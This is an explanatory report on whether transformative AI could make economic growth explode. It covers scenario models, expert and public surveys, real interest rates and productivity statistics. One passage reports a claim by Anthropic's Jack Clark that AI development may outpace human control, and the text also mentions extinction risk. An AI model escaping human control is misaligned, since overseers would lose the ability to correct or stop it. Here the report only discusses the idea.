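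*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) builds a theory on this distinction. Restrepo calls tasks essential for growth "bottleneck work" and the rest "accessory work". As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the accessory work. Growth then depends on how fast computing power expands. A chip factory can double its production without any more footballers or kindergarten teachers, so in this theory human work can survive without slowing the economy.

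Whether a human service is accessory also depends on what people want to buy. Suppose services that only people can provide make up 30% of spending and their output does not grow, while output of everything else grows by 30% a year. Total growth is 21% at first. After about nine years, everything else has grown tenfold. If people regard other goods as poor substitutes for human services, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, those services then take up 81% of spending and total growth falls below 6%. With an elasticity of 2, they shrink to 12% of spending and growth rises to 26%. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, because no society has yet been that rich in machine-made goods.

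Laws could reserve tasks for humans more reliably than consumers' tastes could, for example by requiring a licensed doctor or a human judge. As the rest of the economy grew, each protected task would hold back more potential output, and governments would face growing pressure to relax the rules. But people who do scarce and essential work also tend to earn a larger share of income as everything else gets cheaper, so they would have more to lose from a change in the law and more money to oppose it.

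## What scenario models and expert surveys say

Past automation can't show how quickly AI will take over tasks in the next few years. Some researchers therefore set out possible paths for AI and calculate the growth that would follow from each. Others ask economists, AI specialists and the public for numerical forecasts. Both methods depend on judgement, because no economy has yet gone through such a change.

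### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy up to 2030. Korinek helped write the model in which automated AI research leads to explosive growth, and Charles Jones helped write the one in which weak links hold growth back. Their joint model includes the weak links, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, but not the explosive growth. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper.

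The user of the model has to assume how much paid work AI affects, how often people use it for that work, how much more productive it makes them, and how often AI does the work alone. The model then calculates output, wages and unemployment.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of paid work that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
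| Productivity gain on work done with AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work that it does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| **Results for the start of 2030** | | | |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Workers' share of income (60% without AI) | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment rate (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

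The productivity calculation is mostly multiplication. In the substantial scenario, labour accounts for 60% of costs, AI affects 30% of paid work, and people use it for 40% of that. A productivity gain of 57% is 0.45 in logarithms, so TFP rises by about

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or 3%.

Output rises by more than this because AI makes capital more profitable, which attracts investment. By 2030 the capital stock is 14% larger than it would have been without AI.

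In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56% larger than on the no-AI path. The model's capital stock is worth about three and a half years of output, so the extra machines and data centres would cost about two years of output. Investors would have to pay for nearly all of them between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, spending roughly half of national output every year on top of normal investment. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume capital responds more strongly to higher returns than five years of saving at past rates would allow. They argue that much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which investors around the world can finance and builders can install within a year or two. If capital responded a third as strongly, output would be 21% above the no-AI path instead of 32%, and the extra capital would still cost more than a year's output. The 15% growth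 rate therefore depends on an extraordinary investment boom as well as on very capable AI.

It is also the rate for a single year. Growth in the extreme scenario averages about 8% over the five years to the start of 2030.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, so the table is not a forecast, and the middle column isn't necessarily the most likely. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14% of paid work and people used it for a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all paid work. By 2030, that share would have to rise about threefold in the modest scenario, ninefold in the substantial one and twentyfold in the extreme one. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, Korinek expects the next year or two to show how quickly AI is improving and spreading, though unrelated economic shocks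 could hide the early signs.

### Why the model cannot produce a singularity

AI cannot improve itself in this model. A larger economy spends more on research, and the resulting ideas make workers more productive, but they don't make AI more capable or help it take over more tasks. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than without AI, which Korinek and colleagues say is probably a lower bound. Users have to include any effect of AI on its own development in their assumptions. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide for general readers, says the extreme scenario would probably require AI systems that improve themselves.

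The model also leaves out robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. In the model, AI can affect only office, professional, managerial and sales work, which makes up 62% of the total. Even if AI did all of that work at no cost and investors supplied unlimited capital at today's rate of return, the other 38% would limit output to about seven times its no-AI path (1/0.376)², before any gains from research. The lack of a singularity in these results is therefore not evidence that one is impossible.

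Anthropic sells AI, so it has a commercial interest in how people see AI's economic effects. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who directed the project, has said that the singularity has begun. The estimate of how much work AI already affects comes from usage data for Claude, Anthropic's AI system. The economists also used Claude to help with research and writing. But they published their equations and inputs, and anyone can change the main assumptions in an online version. The commercial interest matters most for the choice of scenarios, which outsiders can't check in the same way.

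Acemoglu, Restrepo and other outside economists commented on a draft, though Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. Anthropic lists the criticisms it has not yet addressed. Some reviewers saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. More than one argued that the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

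### Why GATE grows so much faster

*GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, describes a model of the world economy in which growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year. In the model, investment in computing power and research allows AI to do more tasks. This raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more computing power.

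Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the standard version of their model can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth passes 30% a year when AI can do between 50% and 70% of tasks. They had expected the tasks that still need people to slow growth more. They then added three obstacles: AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, investors doubt that AI will ever do more than 30% of tasks, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. With all three, growth still reaches 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks.

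The elasticity of substitution explains little of the difference from the Anthropic model, since GATE's value is about 0.6, close to Anthropic's 0.5. Three other assumptions matter more:

- Enough computing power and research eventually allow AI to do every task, including physical work, and it needs no robots to do it.
- The number of digital workers grows with investment in computing. In the Anthropic model, the user fixes the pace of automation in advance.
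- A single planner decides how much the world invests. In the standard version described in the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), this planner knows how AI will develop and starts spending long before most of the benefits arrive.

The third assumption leads to a prediction that has already failed. Potlogea and Ho report that the model's best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. OpenAI's Stargate project, among the largest commitments at the time, was for $500 billion. Including two of the obstacles, on research and on investors' doubts, lowers the model's figure only to about 15% of world output. Potlogea and Ho see this as some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI, noting that full automation could eventually take over work for which people now earn about $50 trillion a year. This could be right, but investors may also know about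 obstacles that the model omits. Since investment drives the model's growth, such a large error is a good reason to distrust its dates. Potlogea and Ho call its standard prediction of 23% growth in 2027 "extremely unlikely".

GATE is more useful for showing which assumptions lead to fast growth, and Epoch AI says the results are not its own forecasts. The economist Golub, who reviewed the paper, called some of its assumptions about costs controversial but valued the model as "a starting point to argue about". Leaving out robots and the slow spread of technology makes the model's projected growth too fast, while leaving out progress in technologies other than AI makes it too slow. Like the Anthropic model, GATE cannot represent software improving itself rapidly while the rest of the economy changes little.

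A model by RAND, a US research organisation, gives much smaller numbers. It compares a world where AI only assists people with one where AI is fully autonomous and can replace them. Across many simulations, annual growth is higher in the second world by an average of 3.8 percentage points and a median of 2.6. The average is higher because a minority of simulations produce very fast growth. RAND calls these results an upper bound on the economic benefits, since it assumes that people can make such AI safe and deploy it successfully.

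### What economists and AI specialists expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked for growth forecasts from 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents about eight hours on average.

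They first judged which of three descriptions AI would fit best by the end of 2030:

- **Slow progress.** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate progress.** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
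- **Rapid progress.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can compress years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people, but businesses did not have to be using it yet. Economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance on average, superforecasters 13% and the public 18%. Economists thought moderate progress most likely, at 47%.

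Respondents then forecast US growth twice, first taking everything into account and again assuming rapid progress. The table shows the median forecasts for average growth from 2045 to 2049. The last column gives the median 10th and 90th percentiles. A typical respondent thought there was an 80% chance that growth would be between these two values.

| Group | Growth, everything considered | Growth after rapid AI progress | 10th–90th percentile after rapid progress |
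|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI specialists | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The economists' forecast of 2.5% is well above the official baselines for those years, but even the AI specialists' 5.3% is far below explosive growth. For 2025 to 2029, the economists' median forecast was also 2.5%, or 3.3% assuming rapid progress.

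The economists' median growth forecasts for 2025 to 2029 were 2.0% with slow AI progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. Weighting these by the economists' average probabilities gives 2.5%, the same as their overall forecast. They expect little extra growth because they think even very capable AI would have a limited effect. Giving rapid progress a much higher probability would hardly change the weighted average.

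The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, gives the economists' reasons for doubting that growth will be fast. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build. An ageing population, less immigration and trade wars could offset some of the gains, and some economists doubted that a developed country could sustain growth of 10% or more, because none ever has. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh these obstacles. Some added that US GDP might no longer mean much in such a changed world.

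Slow adoption is a good reason to expect modest growth before 2030, but a weaker one for the late 2040s, almost twenty years after AI has overtaken people at most tasks. The economists' median forecast is 3.5% growth. Under Jones and Tonetti's rule of thumb, that rate with a workforce of constant size means that machines take over about 2% of the remaining human tasks each year, compared with 1.7% since 1950. Automation would therefore be only slightly faster than in the past, even with robots that can work in any factory. Law, public preference or an energy shortage might keep it that slow, but a forecaster who adopts the 3.5% figure should have a specific obstacle in mind.

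### What the experts disagree about

Karger and colleagues found that economists disagree more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive, although much of the debate about AI and growth assumes that people disagree mainly about timing. About four fifths of the total spread in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16% from economists expecting different growth in the same AI scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario would occur. The results for 2050 were similar.

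This finding largely follows from the modest effect economists expect rapid AI progress to have on growth. A quarter of them put the chance of rapid progress at 7% or less, and another quarter at 20% or more. If rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, this 13-point difference changes expected growth by little more than a tenth of a point. If economists believed that rapid progress would bring growth of 30%, the same difference would change expected growth by almost four points, and the arrival of capable AI would become a major source of disagreement about growth.

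Evidence that AI is advancing faster may not change economists' growth forecasts much. In February 2026, a separate panel thought rapid progress was more likely than the main survey's respondents had, but its economic forecasts were almost the same.

Some of the apparent disagreement about economics may actually be about AI. Each scenario combined many abilities, so two people could both assume rapid progress but imagine AI systems with different abilities. Karger and colleagues think this had little effect, because respondents who departed from the descriptions usually did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics.

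### How much weight the survey can bear

The survey is good evidence of what informed people believed at the time, but much weaker evidence about whether growth will explode. The economists' median of 3.5% would be the same whether the most optimistic of them had written 8% or 80%. When Karger and colleagues combined the respondents' full probability ranges, they counted any growth above 10% as 10%, to stop a few extreme answers from dominating the results. Some experts had forecast growth well above that limit, so the combined ranges can't show how much probability the experts gave to explosive growth.

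The respondents also had no past case to learn from. Superforecasters earned their reputation in contests on world events, where they learned within months or a few years whether they were right. Nobody has had such feedback on forecasts of growth after machines overtake people. Karger and colleagues also suspect that respondents relied too heavily on past growth because the survey displayed it prominently. This would pull forecasts towards 2.5% whatever the respondents believed about AI.

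Only about 3% of the experts the researchers contacted completed the survey, and the final sample included just two economists from the "well-known" group of Nobel laureates and other prominent people. Correcting for differences in experience and location hardly changed the results, but the researchers could not correct for a greater interest in AI among those who took part.

The survey also closed in February 2026, before the faster fall in pretraining loss became public and months before AI solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, so its probabilities for rapid progress are probably out of date. Judging by the February panel, its growth forecasts may be less outdated.

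### What the American public expects

In August 2026, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults for Korinek and colleagues. It asked when AI would be able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. It also asked how much people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would need to find new jobs. Just over half the respondents expected AI to be able to run a small online business without employees by 2030. 39% thought AI would make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030, while 40% said it never would.

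The economists entered each person's survey answers into their model to calculate the resulting growth; respondents did not forecast growth themselves. The calculation covered the 3,259 people who had answered all five questions about 2030. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with output 8.6% above the no-AI path and growth of 5.3% in the final year. The middle half of the growth results ranged from 3% to 10%. According to Anthropic, about a tenth of respondents gave answers in line with the extreme scenario.

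When Karger and colleagues asked the public directly for a growth forecast, the median for 2025 to 2029 was 2.4% a year. The model based on the later survey gives an average of about 3.7% over the same period. Opinions may have changed in the months between the surveys, but the difference in method probably explains much of the gap. People in the first survey saw past growth figures and forecast growth themselves, while those in the second answered questions about AI, and the model calculated growth from their answers. People forecasting growth directly can allow for obstacles that the model omits, but they can also more easily repeat past figures.

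The second method's results also depend on how the survey questions are worded. The median respondent expected AI to be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030, which the economists translated into 71% of office and professional work. But when people in those occupations were asked about their own jobs, their median answer was that AI would be able to do tasks taking up 27% of their working hours. Using that figure instead would reduce the model's productivity gain by about 60%.

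## Whether markets and current statistics show a break

Investors forecast growth and lose money when they are wrong. If most of them expected explosive growth within the next few decades, long-term interest rates should already be far above their usual range. If growth did accelerate, statistics on output, productivity and incomes should change too, though perhaps much later than interest rates.

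### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

The rate that matters is the real interest rate, which is what a lender earns after inflation. In the simplest theory,

r = ρ + θ·g.

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth people expect in their consumption, ρ measures their impatience, and θ measures how quickly the value of extra spending falls as they get richer. When θ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich.

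Suppose ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and people expect growth of 2%. A dollar next year is then worth about 2% less to them because they will be richer, and another 1% less because they are impatient, so they will lend only at 3% or more. If they come to expect growth of 10%, they want to spend some of that future income now. They save less and borrow more until the interest rate reaches 11%. A promise of $100 in thirty years then sells for about $4 instead of $41.

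Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) apply this reasoning to AI in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. With the same values of ρ and θ, growth of 30% implies a real rate of 31%. They add that fear of extinction would also raise rates, because people who expect to die soon have little reason to save. A 1% yearly chance of extinction has the same effect as raising ρ by one percentage point. Low real rates are therefore evidence that investors expect neither a boom nor a catastrophe, though high rates would not show which of the two they expected.

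Chow and colleagues tested the link between real interest rates and growth with inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yields measure real rates directly. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher yields tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They also compared real rates with professional forecasters' ten-year growth forecasts, using data from up to 89 countries. When forecasters raised expected growth by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average.

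That result supports the direction of the effect more than its size. With θ at 0.5, the rate in the example would rise from 2% to 6%, half the increase that θ = 1 implies. Changes in growth forecasts also explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in real-rate changes. The main regressions exclude cases where forecasters changed their growth forecast by more than half a point between surveys, so applying them to explosive growth means extrapolating far beyond their sample.

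In the forum essay that became the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely to arrive in that time or investors are badly underestimating it.

### How large a chance bond yields could hide

A third possibility is that investors take explosive growth seriously but think it unlikely. A bond's price is an average over possible futures, weighted by how much investors would value the money in each. In a future where everyone is very rich, or dead, the bond is worth almost nothing to them. If the chance of such a future before the bond matures is p, the price can fall by at most the fraction p. Over a bond's life of T years, this raises the yearly yield by at most

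ln(1/(1−p)) / T.

| Chance of explosive growth or extinction before the bond matures | Largest rise in a 10-year yield | Largest rise in a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

A 10% chance of explosive growth by the 2050s would therefore barely show in 30-year yields. Even a 50% chance might be hard to recognise, because ordinary forces have moved real yields by more than such a chance would. In a March interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin estimated that long-term rates had risen about 3½ points since the worst of the pandemic, probably because of monetary policy. Ten-year yields are much more informative about the next ten years, since a 50% chance of explosive growth in that period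 could add almost seven points to them.

### Real yields in late 2026

Ten-year TIPS, the US government's inflation-linked bonds, sold at a real yield of 2.90% at an auction on 19 November 2026, the highest at any such auction since July 2002, according to the German market report *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026). A year earlier the yield was 1.84%, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Auction Results* (2025). The market yield was 2.91% on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

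A rise of more than a point in a year is large, about what a new 10% chance of explosive growth or extinction within ten years could produce. But there are more ordinary explanations. The German report puts consumer price inflation at 3.8% in October and says investors expected the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to raise interest rates in December. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) attributes the rise to the inflation shock from the war in Iran and to heavy government and corporate borrowing. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that the rise in ordinary ten-year yields between February and September came mostly from real yields rather than higher expected inflation.

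AI has probably caused part of the rise in real rates, though not necessarily by raising expectations of growth. Halperin pointed out that technology companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, citing a Meta bond issue of about $27 billion. This borrowing competes with other borrowing for the same savings, so it would raise real rates even if the data centres turned out to be a poor investment.

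Yields on longer bonds also give no sign that investors expect a growth explosion. On 23 November, ten-year TIPS yielded 2.78% and thirty-year TIPS 3.19%, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), another German report. Together, these yields imply a real rate of about 3.4% from 2036 to 2056. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, that rate corresponds to expected growth of 2.4% a year per person, only slightly above the historical average.

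High real yields have also been a poor guide to booms. The ten-year real yield reached its record of 4.41% in January 2000, at the height of the dot-com boom, but growth over the next two decades was unremarkable. Halperin thought in March that interest rates were evidence against growth of 30%, or even 10%, in the next five to ten years and perhaps the next twenty, but that one could not tell from them whether investors expected 5%.

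### Bond yields when new AI models appear

Because many forces move interest rates, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how rates respond to news about AI. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. If investors take a better model as a sign of faster growth, yields should rise.

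Bond yields fell by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and the decline lasted for about six weeks after a release. To check whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates and measured the change in yields around each set. After correcting for testing many bonds at once, they found that a movement as large as the real one would occur by chance about 4% of the time within 15 trading days either side of a release, and 13% of the time within 30 days either side.

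They also sorted the releases by how forecasts on Metaculus changed afterward. Forecasters moved their expected date for general AI closer after 17 releases and further away after 13. The fall in yields came mostly around the 17 releases that moved the date closer.

In the simplest model, the average release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Neither is an obvious reaction to good news about AI. The cumulative effect is also hard to believe, because thirty falls of 0.1 points would add up to three points, yet the ten-year real yield rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 1.8% in November 2025. Either something else pushed yields up by about three points or the estimated effect is too large.

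Several economists have proposed reasons why yields might fall even though investors expect faster growth:

- **Unequal gains.** If AI replaces most workers, its owners gain while many other people expect to become poorer, and those people save more in safe bonds. A 2026 paper by Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), models this case. Growth rises from 2% to 11%, and the safe interest rate falls to near zero.
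- **Safer government debt.** Faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises public spending. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, estimate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt. If investors fully allowed for this, yields would fall by about 0.7 points.
- **Who controls the models.** Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fall after releases of closed models, which only their owners can run, but rise after releases of open ones, which anyone can download. This would fit the first explanation if investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely.

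The first explanation weakens the interest-rate argument most, because it applies to very fast growth as well as small improvements. But the result depends heavily on how people come to own AI. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) assumed that households with more wealth when AI was invented would control more of the artificial workforce. In that model, households compete to build wealth before the invention, which raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16% during that period. So one economist found that the same expectation could produce rates near zero or above 10% under two sets of plausible assumptions.

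The argument about government debt is a weaker objection. Kung and Paron assume that real rates rise about one for one with growth in the long run, so a forecast of explosive growth should still raise them. The effect they describe also depends on Congress not using the extra revenue to cut taxes, as it did after the surpluses of the late 1990s.

Another objection is that the effect of expected growth on saving depends on what people will be able to buy. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) points out that economic growth "is not really one thing". Someone who expects to have ten times as much of today's goods has little reason to save, but someone who expects a cure for ageing to go on sale in 2045 has a very good reason to. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could keep extra money valuable however rich people become, and that expected growth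 would then leave real rates unchanged.

Investors could also be wrong. Someone convinced that growth will explode in the 2040s could bet against long-term bonds, but might wait many years for other investors to agree, and would collect nothing if AI caused extinction. Markets therefore correct mistakes about distant events more slowly than mistakes about next year's profits. Companies that invest in AI also seem to expect more growth than bondholders do. Andrews and Farboodi cite work by Wachter and Wachter, who argue that technology companies' heavy spending implies high expected growth, with great uncertainty.

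Share prices don't settle the disagreement. Faster growth would raise future profits but also the interest rate at which investors discount them, so shares in general could rise or fall. Chow and colleagues note that the profits might also go to companies the public can't invest in, or that governments might seize them. A boom in AI shares shows that investors expect some firms to make a great deal of money, which could happen even if the economy were growing at 3%.

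### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in economic statistics rather than market prices. In his model, growth accelerates only if firms can easily replace other inputs with computers and software. If they can, information capital should take a rising share of spending even as its price falls. Capital as a whole should grow faster than output and earn a larger share of income, and productivity growth should rise.

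Shares of spending are useful because they can change before total growth does. In the example where information starts at 2% of spending and takes about 155 years to reach half, its share is 3.3% after twenty years, an increase of about two thirds. By then, total growth has risen by only 0.13 percentage points, far too little to notice.

Nordhaus concluded in 2015 that the singularity "is not near", and he kept that conclusion in the 2021 published version. In Jones and Tonetti's data, computers' share of US business income has fallen since 2000, so the spending test still looked negative. But those figures mostly predate the data-centre boom, so they are weak evidence about what AI is doing now.

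The boom also makes one of the tests harder to interpret. Capital grows faster as soon as companies start building, whether or not anyone will want what the new capital produces, so a bubble would pass the test as easily as an approaching singularity would. The return on capital is more informative. Suppose capital receives 40% of income and the capital stock rises by 10% relative to output. If capital's share stays at 40%, each dollar of capital earns about 9% less than before, which suggests that companies are running out of profitable uses for it. If the share rises to 44%, the return has not fallen.

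In the Anthropic model's extreme scenario, workers' share of income falls from about 60% to 45% by 2030, or by more than four percentage points a year from now on. Statisticians could hardly miss a drop that fast. In the modest scenario, the share falls by less than one percentage point in total, and normal fluctuations would hide the change.

### Data centres and the gains from using AI

AI can raise growth because companies spend on it or because it helps people produce more. These effects appear in different places in the national accounts, and only the second could keep growth accelerating.

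The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US GDP, counts a new data centre as investment in the period when a company builds it. It subtracts imported chips and equipment because other countries produced them. US output is a little over $30 trillion a year, so data-centre spending has to rise by about $300 billion in a year to add one percentage point to growth. If half the money goes on imports, spending has to rise by $600 billion. If spending then stays at the new level, it adds nothing to growth the year after, so a building boom can keep growth high only while spending keeps rising.

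The gains from using AI should appear in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' productivity figures. Total factor productivity (TFP) measures these gains better than output per hour, which also rises when companies buy more equipment for each worker.

So far those gains are probably too small to find. Korinek and colleagues estimated that in mid-2026 people were using AI for 1.4% of all paid work. If it makes that work 35% more productive, as in their modest scenario, the calculation they use for TFP gives

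0.6 × 0.014 × 0.30 = 0.0025,

or a quarter of one per cent. Spread over three years, this is less than a tenth of a point of growth a year. Even if the true figure were three times as large, it would be smaller than the usual differences between one year and the next. So if productivity has grown unusually fast or slowly in 2026, the use of AI is unlikely to be the main reason.

Total growth also varies a lot for ordinary reasons. In March, Halperin put US growth at 2% or 3% and recalled that it reached only about 4% in the late 1990s. The CBO's range for 2026 implies about a one-in-six chance that growth exceeds 3.9%, without any break in the trend. One strong year, or a few strong quarters, would therefore not show that a singularity had begun, particularly during a construction boom.

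### Clark's lecture in Bangkok

Jack Clark of Anthropic made a much bolder claim on 17 October 2026, in a lecture to finance officials at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. He said there was growing evidence of a "singularity" in which the development of AI outpaces human control, according to Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026). This claim is more cautious than his earlier remark that the singularity has begun.

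AI could escape human control while GDP grew by 2%, so current growth statistics can't refute Clark's claim, but they don't support it either. The relevant evidence comes from AI research, such as the faster fall in pretraining loss and the wave of mathematical proofs.

Clark did make one claim that economic data can test. He said that under certain conditions US output could reach $44 trillion by 2030, almost 50% more than now. Financial Express reports that the figure comes from the extreme scenario of the Anthropic model. In that model, output would grow to about $33.5 trillion by 2030 without AI, and AI adds the other $11 trillion.

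To reach $44 trillion by the start of 2030, the economy would have to grow by about 12% a year from October 2026. If growth stayed at 3% until the end of 2027, it would have to average roughly 18% over the following two years. The scenario could therefore start to look implausible quite soon, which makes it more useful than a prediction about 2050.

### How early an acceleration would show

Growth of 12% would be obvious within a year, but a slow acceleration could go unnoticed for much longer. Li and colleagues worked out how many AI improvements an observer would need to see to distinguish steady from accelerating progress.

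These assumptions make it as easy as possible to tell whether progress is accelerating. The observer sees exactly when each improvement arrives and knows how often improvements arrived at the start. Either improvements keep arriving at the same average rate, or each one speeds up the arrival of the next by a known percentage. The observer decides once between these two explanations, and must have at most a 5% chance of error whichever is true. The table again starts from software efficiency that doubles in about four and a half months, and its last column applies if progress is accelerating.

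| Gain from each improvement | Improvements needed | Efficiency by then (start = 1) | Average time to a decision | Average time left before the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 3.6 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 17 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 512 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 100,000 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

An observer can recognise the acceleration with well over half the time still left if progress consists of many small steps, but with almost no time left to act if it comes in a few large jumps. Real observers are worse off in either case, because they see only model releases and published papers, which are an incomplete record of the ideas behind them. They also don't know how strong the acceleration would be, and Li and colleagues show that no fixed number of observations can rule out an arbitrarily weak one.

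The same kind of calculation works for output. Of the two economies described at the beginning of the report, one grows at a steady 3%, and the other starts at 3% and accelerates towards infinity in year 67. If random events move each year's growth up or down by about 1.7 percentage points (roughly the uncertainty in the CBO's forecast for 2026), an economist who knows both paths exactly needs 28 years of data to tell them apart with at most a 5% chance of error. By then the accelerating economy is growing at about 5% a year, and 32 years later it will be growing at 30%.

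Steady growth figures are correspondingly weak evidence that growth will stay steady. If this economist starts by thinking the two paths equally likely, ten typical years of steady growth raise the probability of the steady path only to about 54%. Twenty such years raise it to about 85%.

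## How a possible break should change a long-run forecast

Growth figures may not show for decades whether the economy is on a steady path or an accelerating one. A forecaster who must publish now can allow for both by using a mixture of models. The forecaster gives each model a weight equal to their own probability that it is right. To find the overall chance of an outcome, the forecaster multiplies its probability under each model by that model's weight and adds up the results.

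### A worked example

Suppose there is a 90% chance that output per person grows by 2% a year for the next 50 years, which multiplies it by 2.7, and a 10% chance that it grows by 2% a year for 25 years and then by 20% a year for another 25. In the explosive case, output per person ends up about 157 times its present level (1.02^25 × 1.2^25). The 10% is only illustrative, though Davidson's 2021 estimate of the probability of explosive growth this century was similar.

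| Output after 50 years (today = 1) | Steady growth | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Mean | 2.7 | 18 |
| Certain output that would be equally good | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Value of an extra unit of income | 0.372 | 0.335 |

The median would stay at 2.7 until the chance of the explosive branch reached 50%, so publishing only the median leaves out the possible break. The mean of 18 is also misleading, because it corresponds to growth of 6% a year, which is not the average in either branch. It is also very sensitive to the details of the explosive branch. If growth there reached 30% instead of 20%, the mean would be 118.

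The last two rows set θ, which measures how quickly extra spending loses value, to 1. Economists call this logarithmic utility, which means every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being. On this assumption, the gamble is as good as a guaranteed fourfold rise in output.

### Benefits in the distant future

With θ at 1, an extra unit of income is worth 1/2.7, or 0.372, under steady growth. In the mixture it is worth

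0.9 × 0.372 + 0.1 × 1/157 = 0.335.

The explosive branch therefore raises expected output almost sevenfold but lowers the value of a fixed future benefit by only 10%. Over 50 years, this has the same effect as adding 0.2 percentage points to the yearly discount rate. Even infinite output in the explosive branch could not lower the value further, because extra income never has negative value. If a flood barrier will prevent a fixed amount of damage in 50 years, a government should count that benefit at 90% of its usual value, which would change the decision only if the case for building was already marginal.

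Some benefits grow with the economy. A policy that saves 1% of output saves 58 times as much in the explosive branch as in the steady one. With logarithmic utility, each unit saved in the explosive branch is worth 1/58 as much, so the two effects cancel and the possible explosion does not change the policy's value.

### Public debt

According to World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, the CBO projects that US federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056, even with its small allowance for AI. Suppose a growth explosion would make that debt negligible relative to GDP. A 10% chance of an explosion lowers the average forecast for 2056 to 158%, but there is still a 90% chance that debt reaches 175%, so a sensible plan for the debt has to work without an explosion.

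The US administration's forecast of 3% growth relies partly on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026). With this growth, higher tariffs and lower interest rates, the administration expects the deficit to halve over ten years instead of doubling.

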